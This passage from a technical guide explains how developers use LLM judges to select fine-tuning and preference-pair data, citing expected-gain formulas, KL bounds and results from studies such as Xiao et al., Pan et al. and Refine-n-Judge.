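| Explain a tax rule | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Plan a database migration | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Five common rules would keep these candidates:

| Rule | Synonym | Email | Tax rule | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each prompt | C | A | A | B |
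| Best four overall | A, B, C, D | – | – | – |
| Best for each prompt, if it scores at least 0.50 | C | A | A | – |
| Best for each prompt, if it leads by at least 0.05 | – | A | A | – |
| Highest and lowest as a preference pair | C over D | A over D | A over B | B over C |

### When each rule makes sense

Keeping the best candidate for each prompt preserves the mix of prompts and relies only on comparisons within a prompt, which preference labels support. It is a sensible default for a developer who chose the prompts deliberately. Its weakness is that it keeps a prompt's best answer even when that answer scores low, as with the migration prompt, where it adds an answer that scored only 0.31.

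Taking the best four overall fills the dataset with synonyms and drops the three harder prompts. Real scores can produce nearly the same result. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores lay between prompts. Suppose the variation between prompts and the variation within them are both normally distributed, and the developer keeps the top quarter of a large pool with four candidates per prompt. A prompt whose average score is one standard deviation above the mean would keep about 2.6 of its four candidates on average, while one a standard deviation below would have about a 1 in 200 chance of keeping any. Overall selection therefore makes sense only when a score means the same thing on every prompt, as the share of tests a program passes might. Even then, it is wise to limit each prompt to one or two candidates.

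A quality threshold removes prompts the model can't yet answer well. It needs scores with a stable meaning, which pairwise votes don't provide. A developer with only pairwise votes can add a barely acceptable reference answer to each prompt's candidates and drop the prompt if no candidate beats the reference. The dropped prompts are worth reading because they show where the model is weakest.

Dropping prompts with no clear winner matters more for preference pairs than for SFT. If two excellent answers tie, SFT can use either, but a preference pair trains the model to favour one over the other, often for no good reason. If the judge correctly estimates a 55% chance that the chosen answer is better, 45% of such pairs will have the wrong label.

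Lambert recommends testing any of these rules against a matched random control, which picks either one output per prompt or from the whole pool, depending on which the judge does. If the judge's selection doesn't train a better model than the random one, either the judge or the candidates are providing no useful signal.

### The expected gain

A developer can estimate in advance how much quality the best-per-prompt rule should add. Suppose the quality of the model's answers to one prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best of n answers is then, on average, s × e_n above the mean, where

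e_n = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Any of the n draws can be the highest, which gives the factor n. The other n − 1 draws must all fall below it, which gives the factor Φ(z)^(n − 1).

With normally distributed scores, recovery equals the judge's within-prompt correlation r, so the expected gain from selection is

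gain = r × s × e_n

The table gives the gain, in standard deviations of quality, for a weak judge and a good one. Landesberg measured the correlations on 5,000 prompts for GPT-5 and on 500 for GPT-5.2.

| Candidates per prompt | Perfect judge (e_n) | r = 0.70 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
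| 200 | 2.75 | 1.92 | 0.74 |

Sampling more candidates does little to make up for a weak judge. Choosing from eight candidates with the weak judge produces about the same gain as choosing from two with the good judge. Matching the good judge's gain from eight candidates would require roughly 5,000 candidates per prompt with the weak judge.

The gain also depends on s, the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. If s is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the good judge adds 0.10 with eight candidates and the weak one adds about 0.04.

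These figures assume independent samples, normally distributed quality and scores, no ties, and a correlation that is as strong at the top of the range as in the middle. Ties alone can lower the gain noticeably. GPT-5's recovery of 21% means its real gain from four candidates was closer to 0.22 standard deviations than 0.28. The formula also overestimates the gain when most answers are good and a few are terrible, because the best answer is then only slightly better than a typical one. For large n, the assumption about the top of the range is the riskiest, since an unusual output may get an extreme score for a reason unrelated to quality.

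### How far selection moves the outputs

Selection also changes what kind of output the model learns from. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary samples. For best-of-n selection it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranks. Each possible output has a position u, from 0 for the one the judge ranks lowest to 1 for the one it ranks highest. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n falls at u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected outputs, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 for four candidates, 1.20 for eight, 1.84 for sixteen and 4.30 for two hundred.

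Researchers long used this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however many samples the developer draws, because selection can at most return the better output every time. But the formula grows without limit as n increases. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long answers, but can be far too high for one-word answers.

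Beirami and colleagues also showed that the judge scores the output selected from n candidates above a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With eight candidates the limit is 89%, because a ninth sample has a one in nine chance of being the best of all nine.

The bound does not depend on the judge's accuracy. A judge that consistently ranks answers by an irrelevant feature can move the distribution as far as an excellent judge can, but without the gain in quality. Developers therefore have good reason to keep n small when the judge is weak.

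*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way and extends it to other measures, including the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when selection makes ordinary outputs rare. The bound on this divergence, n − 1 − log n, grows much faster, from 1.6 for four candidates to 12.2 for sixteen. This is because the selected sample falls in the judge's lower half only if all n samples do, which with eight candidates happens once in 256 prompts. If that lower half contains a style the judge merely dislikes, the style almost disappears from the training data.

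### Which output to reject

For a preference pair, developers usually take the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this works well with a few candidates but badly with many.

They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they sampled up to 200 outputs, scored them with a reward model and trained the models on the resulting pairs with DPO. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with an automated evaluator, and reported win rates adjusted for length.

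Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%. Training on the highest- and lowest-scored of two samples raised it to 31.9%, and using five samples raised it to 45.2%. Going to 20 samples added less than two points, and the result then fell to 43.0% with 60 samples and 42.0% in an extra run with 400. The training loss stayed low throughout, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the decline.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues marked seven positions in each prompt's 200 scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They took the output closest to each position and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings. They then trained four starting models on each dataset, producing 84 models. The best results generally came from rejecting the output two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the chosen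 output kept the same, this raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. None of the 84 models did worse than the model it started from.

The follow-up with 400 samples gives a clearer view of how much the exact position matters. These are win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected output | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
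| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

When the highest-scoring output is the chosen one, performance is nearly the same whether the rejected output scores at the mean or as far as two standard deviations below it. It drops if the rejected output is a low-scoring outlier or is almost as good as the chosen one.

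Xiao and colleagues attribute the trouble with outliers to overfitting. As n grows, the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens. The loss on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs soon approaches its minimum, and the model stops learning anything useful from them. The paper's derivation puts the reward model's scores directly into the DPO loss, although that loss depends on the probabilities assigned by the model being trained. The explanation is still plausible, because the worst of several hundred outputs may be broken in some obvious way that the model learns to avoid almost at once. The training curves fit this explanation, since these pairs reached the lowest loss of the six datasets compared.

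One simple proposed rule is to choose the best of all n outputs and reject the lowest-scoring of five random ones. The lowest of five is described as a stand-in for an output two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below, but that is well within the range that works. Under this rule, results improved up to 200 samples for three of the models and up to 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The pattern was similar with a second reward model.

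Most developers don't need the extra samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about four points higher with 400 samples and a rejected output two standard deviations below the mean than with the ordinary five-sample pairing, but this took 80 times as much sampling. In the running example, the lowest of eight candidates is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer can safely use it as the rejected output.

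### The quality of the chosen output

The quality of the chosen response seems to matter more than which response is rejected. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt from several sources and ranked them with a reward model. They held either the chosen or the rejected response fixed and varied the other. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

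| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. Results on other benchmarks varied less. On the Open Assistant prompts, instruction following fell below the starting model's in every version.

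Pan and colleagues also derived the distribution that DPO would reach if training fully minimized its loss. With π_c and π_r for the distributions of chosen and rejected outputs, it is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x) )^(1/β)

An output gains probability if it is more common among the chosen outputs than among the rejected ones. If it almost never appears among the chosen outputs, the ratio of its chosen frequency to its rejected frequency is close to zero whether it makes up 5% or 20% of the rejected ones. This is why making bad rejected outputs even worse has little effect. Pairs also need some contrast, because if the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing.

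Pan and colleagues proved that if the chosen outputs are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training, DPO with a small β approximates SFT on the chosen outputs, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, and this form of DPO gave 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%. A developer who has excellent chosen outputs may therefore lose little by using SFT alone.

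These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues. The worst of five responses is rarely as extreme as the outliers among 400 samples, and Pan's "best" and "high" responses were further apart than Xiao's two highest positions. Pan's best responses could come from another, stronger model, but a developer sampling from one model can improve the chosen response only by generating more candidates or using a better judge.

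### How wide the gap should be

Earlier studies disagree about the best size for the margin, the difference in score between the chosen and rejected outputs. Pan and colleagues cite two that favour wide margins and two, including Xiao's, that favour moderate ones. Wide margins often come with higher-quality chosen outputs, so they tested the effects of margin and quality separately. When they kept the chosen outputs the same and widened the average margin from 1.34 to 4.51 on the reward model's scale, the win rate rose only from 28.4% to 29.2%. In a set with higher-quality chosen outputs, widening the margin from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 percentage points. Raising the quality of the chosen outputs at a roughly constant margin added between 7.1 and 8.7 points.

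In one reported experiment, pairing the best output with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. If that holds generally, a developer can build preference pairs from a knockout tournament, which identifies the best output but doesn't reliably identify the worst.

It is less likely to hold with a weak judge, because a wide margin also makes wrong labels less likely. Under the normal model above, with eight candidates and r = 0.70, the highest-scoring output is truly better than the lowest-scoring one about 96% of the time and better than a random other candidate about 82% of the time. With r = 0.27, the figures are 71% and 62%. A weaker judge therefore gives more reason to use the lowest-scoring candidate in a small group as the rejected output.

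Some evidence favors prompts with narrow margins between response scores. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored all the responses to each prompt and calculated the average and variance of the scores. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance, then split the rest by average score. The group with high averages and low variance contained 33% of the data. They trained Llama-3-8B on each group of UltraFeedback data with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen reference model, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval.

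| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random 33% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Low variance, high average | 17.7% | 25.2% |

Training on the selected third of the data beat training on the full set by a wide margin with SimPO, but only came close to it with DPO. Selection also helped less in other tests. Mistral-7B trained with DPO scored 6.7% on AlpacaEval using the selected third and 6.8% using a random third. On a second preference dataset, all the groups scored within about a point of one another.

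Both conditions seemed necessary. With SimPO, selecting only for a high average gave 4.8%, selecting only for low variance gave 6.3%, and selecting for both gave 25.2%. That jump is surprisingly large, although the combination also did better on other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the three selections scored 42.8%, 40.3% and 50.9%, respectively.

The advantage of high averages fits Pan's finding about chosen outputs, but the advantage of low variance seems to contradict the rule of dropping prompts without a clear winner. The source of the labels may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues mostly sorted prompts by the responses' similarity to a reference answer but used existing preference labels from GPT-4, so a narrow gap in similarity did not mean that GPT-4's preference was uncertain. In the running example, the same judge would measure the gap and supply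 the label, so pairs with narrow gaps would be mislabeled more often. A reasonable compromise is to drop pairs where the verdict changes with the order of the responses and keep those where the margin is small but consistent.

### Keeping a wide range of prompts

Any rule that removes prompts can narrow the dataset. Selecting for high average scores favours tasks the model already does well, which is also a drawback of overall selection. Keeping the hardest examples instead can also narrow the data.

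Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets. Random selection often matched or beat the difficulty measures.

They traced this to coverage, meaning how well a subset represents the full dataset. To measure it, they converted each example to a numerical representation, grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. The further the shares diverged, the lower the trained model's accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. These correlations combine subsets of different sizes, so they may partly reflect size, since a tiny subset covers less and also trains a worse model.

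The researchers then selected directly for coverage by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this was about as good as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied mixture of instructions, it did somewhat better:

| Subset of Tülu 3 | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
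|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, random | 61.2% | 48.8% | 36.5% |
| 5%, coverage | 62.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| 25%, random | 61.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| 25%, coverage | 62.6% | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| All data | 62.2% | 48.5% | 45.9% |

The evidence against selecting by difficulty is stronger than the evidence for clustering over random choice, because the gains are small and coverage selection did worse on programming at 5%. Taking the hardest example from each cluster also brought no improvement.

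Selecting for difficulty worked better in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026). Han and Huang ranked examples by how much each one helped a model with related instructions when placed in its prompt. The top 10% by this measure and the hardest 10% shared only 10.1% of their examples on one dataset, about what chance would give, and 14.4% on another. Yet a subset selected for difficulty trained nearly as good a model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the first dataset, they compared models trained on the selected subsets with a model trained on all the data. Wins exceeded losses by 21.5% of the test prompts for their method and 19.8% for the difficulty measure.

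The number of prompts also matters when labels are limited. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) fixed the total number of outputs to label and varied the number per prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on the best and worst output for each prompt, then used a reward model to compare its answers with the original model's.

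| Outputs labelled per prompt | Share of prompts used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 57.1% to 57.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 25% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 1.6% | 52.9% |

Concentrating the budget on a few prompts clearly hurt results only at the extreme. The paper's method generated 128 outputs for each prompt but labelled only two, chosen to be similar to the other outputs but different from each other. This raised the win rate to 60.3%. When the two didn't have to differ, the win rate fell to 55.3%, below the rate for a random pair, probably because two typical outputs are often nearly the same.

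For the running example, the protection that takes the least work is to cluster the 1,000 prompts before selection and compare each cluster's share before and after. If a threshold removes most of the programming prompts, the developer can lower it for that cluster or sample more candidates there. Han and Huang's method also goes down the ranked list from the top and skips any example that is too similar to one already selected, a check that works with any ranking.

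## What selection does to the trained model

Fine-tuning on the 1,000 chosen examples will probably improve the model, but fine-tuning on almost any decent answers to those prompts might have helped as much. The developer can measure the judge's contribution only by comparing this model with one trained on answers the judge did not choose.

### What a fair test needs

The basic test is the matched random control that Lambert recommends. Two training runs start from the same model. For each prompt, one run trains on the answer the judge chose and the other on a random candidate. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two trained models comes from the choice of answers or from chance.

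The two datasets must be the same size. A small selected set can match the full data even if the judge chose no better than chance. Pandia and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at or before half of the data for most selection methods, including random selection. On data this repetitive, almost any half would match the whole. A third run on all 8,000 candidates is still useful because it shows whether the developer should discard any of them. Counting tokens as well as examples also helps, since a judge that prefers long answers picks a dataset with more text.

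How much a selection method appears to help also depends on how the random baseline is drawn. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, drew 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 in two ways. Models trained on a plain random draw scored 18.4% on AlpacaEval, while those trained on a random draw balanced across the data sources scored 33.2%. A selection method that scored 30% would beat the first baseline by 11.6 points but fall 3.2 points short of the second.

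Several automated methods in that study scored lower than both random baselines. Picking the examples that the model predicted worst gave an average of 34.2% over seven tasks, compared with 40.9% and 42.2% for the baselines. The best method, which picked examples whose internal representations resembled those of a few samples from the target task, averaged 46.4%. None of the methods was an LLM judge, so these results aren't evidence against judges, but they are a reason to include a random baseline.

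Length can distort the comparison during both selection and evaluation. If the judge prefers long answers, the trained model will write long answers, and an evaluator with the same bias will prefer them. A developer can use win rates adjusted for length and add a run trained on the longest candidate for each prompt. Choosing by length is a strong baseline, since it beat the yes/no judge of Scheurer and colleagues.

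The judge that selected the training data should not also evaluate the trained model. Training moves the model toward that judge's preferences, so the judge may rate the model as improved even if nobody else does. People, a program that checks answers, or a model from another family would be better evaluators, although Kohli's results on shared errors mean that a second model is only partly independent.

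Chance also matters, because the effects are often small. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, so a result of 53% could easily be luck. That interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, which the developer can only measure by training more than once.

### Refine-n-Judge

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, used a judge to decide between successive drafts of one answer instead of between independent samples. One model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, does all the work:

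1. It writes feedback on the current answer, covering accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
2. It rewrites the answer using that feedback.
3. It scores the old and new answers on each criterion, adds up the scores and picks a winner. The researchers swap the positions of the two answers to reduce position bias.
4. If the new answer wins, it becomes the current one and the loop repeats. If the old answer wins, the loop stops and keeps it. The loop also stops after ten rounds.

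The result is a chain of answers to each prompt, each of which the judge preferred to the one before.

The researchers first compared the answers themselves on four datasets: conversations from UltraChat and OpenAssistant, questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, and a set of titles that need acronyms. On the first three, GPT-4 preferred the refined answers to answers written in one attempt 84.8% to 89.0% of the time. On the acronyms, where the researchers measured accuracy directly, refinement scored 81.2% and a single attempt 74.8%. This gain is real but looks much more modest than the win rates.

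GPT-4 also preferred the loop's refined answers to those from ordinary best-of-n selection, in which the same model wrote ten answers and picked the best, 98.4% of the time. Refinement took an average of 3.4 rounds of three calls each, so it used about as many model calls as writing ten answers and choosing one. Such a lopsided result suggests that rewriting produces a recognizably different kind of answer, which GPT-4 may prefer for its fullness or polish as well as its correctness. The test compared only answers, so it doesn't show which method trains a better model.

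For the training experiment, the researchers ran the loop on about 78,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with SFT on the final, refined answers, and trained two more copies on the original answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the model trained on refined answers.

| Evaluator | 8B model | 70B model |
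|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, more than 74% with GPT-4 as the evaluator, which the table does not support. The abstract also reports a 19% gain on MT-Bench, which matches the 8B model's rise from 6.3 before any of this training to 7.5. The gain is 9% over the model trained on the original answers, which scored 6.9. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, the refined answers added 2.7 points for the 8B model and 2.6 for the 70B model.

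Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper names as its refiner and judge, gave the highest win rates in both columns. For the 8B model, its win rate was almost eight points higher than the one GPT-4 gave. This is what one would expect if an evaluator favours outputs shaped by its own preferences, so the other three rows are the better guide.

The experiment passes part of the test, since the training sets cover the same prompts and three of the evaluators come from other families. But no model was trained on unjudged rewrites, so the results can't separate the judge's contribution from the rewriter's. Other results in the paper suggest that the judge's share was small. Most of the Tülu prompts went through only one or two refinements, and after that many rounds GPT-4 preferred the full loop about as often as one that kept rewriting without a judge. The full loop pulled ahead only in later rounds, winning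 up to 72.5% of the time.

The judge's choices also became less consistent as the answers improved. When the researchers repeated its comparisons ten times in random order, it chose the first refinement every time but later ones only about 80% of the time. Its choice between the final answer and the rewrite it had rejected was close to random. This does little harm to SFT, since either answer would do. For preference pairs, the first and last answers in such a chain are a better choice than the last two.

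### Judge-selected data against random data

*AlpaGasus* (2023) made this kind of selection popular. The researchers used ChatGPT to score the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset, then trained a model on the 9,000 with the best scores. A later selection method, *Add-One-In* (2025), still uses that subset as a benchmark. The subset beat the full dataset, but this mainly shows that the original data contained many poor examples. More recent experiments are more informative because they compare selected data with random samples of the same size, but their results conflict.

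*GraphForge* (2026), which trains agents for office work such as editing spreadsheets, supports using a judge. The researchers sampled up to four attempts at each of 2,000 tasks, and a judge scored each attempt against a rubric. They kept the best attempt at a task if it scored above 0.95, which left 462 training examples after further checks. They then trained three models from the same checkpoint, with equal numbers of examples and equal training budgets. They trained one on this judge's choices, another on the choices of a judge that saw the rubric without the pointers to evidence or the instructions for verifying each item, and the third on random choices from the same pool.

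Training on examples selected by the judge with the evidence produced the largest gains. Gains were smaller when the judge lacked the evidence, and on some measures the resulting model did worse than the starting checkpoint. Random selection was the weakest overall. On one of the three benchmarks, the results were too noisy to separate the two judges. With 462 examples, the finding could depend on a few of them, but the design is close to ideal, and the results suggest that giving the judge evidence to check against matters as much as having a judge.

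*OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project that builds training data for reasoning models, reached the opposite result. The researchers started with 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, applied one filter at a time, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. These are the results for filtering answers to mathematics questions.

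| Filter | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 41.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 | 14.8 | 46.7 |
| English answers only | 41.1 | 63.1 | 14.2 | 48.6 |
| Answers verified by GPT | 40.0 | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 |

Training on the set verified by GPT produced a slightly worse model than training on the random half, by 1.6 points. That is about two and a half standard errors, so the difference is probably not all chance, though it is one of several comparisons. For code and science, the best filters were a small text classifier and a preference for the longest answers. In every subject, training on the full set worked about as well as training on any filtered half, so the researchers stopped filtering answers.

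The null result has several possible explanations. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model, so most of its answers may already have been good enough. The verifier may also have rejected correct answers to the hardest questions because it couldn't confirm them, which would remove some of the most useful examples. Finally, the filter passed or failed each answer rather than picking the best of several answers to the same question, so the experiment tests a quality threshold more directly than it tests best-of-n selection.

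Judging the questions worked better. For code, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini how difficult each question was and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a model answer each question directly and kept the questions that drew the longest responses. The best filters improved average scores by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code compared with selecting questions at random. A developer with a limited judging budget might therefore spend some of it on judging questions.

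*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit, even though the data contained planted errors. Small Qwen3 models wrote questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The researchers corrupted about 20% of the samples, for instance by making an answer contradict its source. Each answer then had to satisfy two judges, one that checked it against the source passage and one that scored its general quality without seeing the source.

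The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. They measured how closely its outputs matched reference answers using ROUGE-L, which scores shared wording from 0 to 1.

| Model that wrote the data | Unfiltered | Filtered by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 |

Using a larger model to write the data helped far more than filtering did. The researchers say that most differences within a row could be noise. The study has no random baseline, and its main text doesn't state whether the training sets were the same size. If they were not, the filtered sets may have been much smaller, because the two judges together rejected 58% to 67% of the samples in one test with the largest judge. The filtered data would then have done at least as well with fewer than half the examples,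 a better result for filtering than it looks. ROUGE-L is also an imprecise measure here, because an answer with one wrong figure shares nearly all its words with the correct answer.

The study found clearer evidence of a problem with judges that can't see the source. On a separate dataset of conversations with known labels, a general quality score accepted only 14% to 45% of the answers that were faithful to their source, depending on the judge. The *GraphForge* result also suggests that developers who want factual training data should give the judge the relevant facts.

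A fourth comparison used ordinary text instead of answers to prompts. In *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues took a million passages from a general web corpus and selected 20,000 for each of four subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated every passage, either by giving it one overall score or by judging it against ten written rules. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-1B, for film reviews and medicine, and Llama 3 8B for mathematics and code.

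| Training data | Film reviews | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
| All 1 million passages | 45.5 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| Random 20,000 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| One overall score | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Ten rules | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

Text selected by the ten rules beat randomly selected text in every subject. In code, however, most of the ten-point advantage arose because training on random text lowered the model's score. Training on the selected text raised the score 3.2 points above the starting model's. A fair test should therefore include the starting model's score as well as the random baseline.

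The researchers drew passages at random with probability proportional to e^v, where v is a passage's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so no passage was more than e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as any other. It is surprising that such a mild preference changed the results by as much as ten points, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Most of these results fit the earlier formula, in which the expected gain grows with the judge's within-prompt correlation and the spread in quality among the candidates. An agent can fail at office tasks in many ways, and the judge with evidence could detect those failures. Answers from a strong reasoning model differed less in quality. In the study with planted errors, filtering helped most when the weakest model had written the data. The preference-pair experiment by Pan and colleagues also fits, since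 the candidates came from several models of different strength and choosing the better output mattered a great deal. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways.

### Filters checked against people

A null result in training may mean that the judge removed the wrong examples. Comparing its decisions with people's can show whether this happened. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, made this comparison while cleaning up question-answer pairs about two technical manuals. The pairs were for testing, not training, but the filter works the same way for both.

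Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only the pairs that scored 10. Separately, domain experts reviewed 50 pairs from each manual. They marked 24 of the 100 as ill-formed, meaning the question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without its original context. The filter had removed 17 of those 24 (about 71%).

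That figure does not show how many sound pairs the filter also removed, but the totals allow a rough estimate. The filter dropped 26% of the pairs for one manual and 32% for the other, or about 29 of every 100 in an evenly split sample. If 17 of those 29 were ill-formed, the other 12 were sound, which is about one in six of the 76 sound pairs. The share of ill-formed pairs would fall from 24% to about 10%. Losing those sound pairs is worthwhile for a test set, but for training data it depends on whether they were the difficult ones.

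Agreement on average scores is a weaker check on a filter than agreement on individual examples, because two sets of ratings can have the same average and still disagree about which examples to remove. *Terminal-World* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that work at a command line, had four judge models rate tasks on five criteria and found that human scores were close to the judges' averages. Besides comparing averages, a developer checking a filter should count the bad examples it removed and the good ones it kept.

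### What developers report doing

Developers' reports show that they use selection widely, although a description of a pipeline isn't evidence that every step in it helps. For Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to choose among sampled outputs and repeated its fine-tuning process over six rounds. It also filtered the resulting data with two judges, the same reward model, whose top quarter of scores counted as high quality, and a Llama model that rated each example on a short scale. The judges often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this found more of the good examples in an internal test.

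DeepSeek's developers relied more on answers that a program could check, according to their January 2025 report on R1. They sampled several outputs per prompt from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. Where no rule could check an answer, they had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the output against a reference answer. They also removed outputs that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

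*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, describes how to build preference pairs without a judge. The chosen answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The larger model's answer is nearly always better, so the developers don't need to check each pair. They also built pairs with GPT-4.1 as the judge and had to deal with its bias toward long answers.

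The same pipeline also filters responses with simple rules. The developers removed any response in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, to keep the model reasoning in English. They also removed extremely repetitive responses. Reasoning models sometimes produce these even when they reach the right answer, so a judge that checks only the final answer would keep them.

Reports from 2026 describe similar methods at a larger scale. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers trained a model with reinforcement learning, sampled four attempts per question from it, and applied three filters, which left about a million examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the pre-training checkpoint on those examples and began the next stage of reinforcement learning from that copy. The selected examples pass on to the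 second model what the first one learned, with less compute than extending the reinforcement learning to a million examples would take.

Judges for large datasets have to use little compute per example. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into questions and answers for training models from scratch. A judge with 3.8 billion parameters scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the developers keep pairs scoring at least 4. In practice, this also filters out malformed questions, as well as answers that the source document doesn't support.

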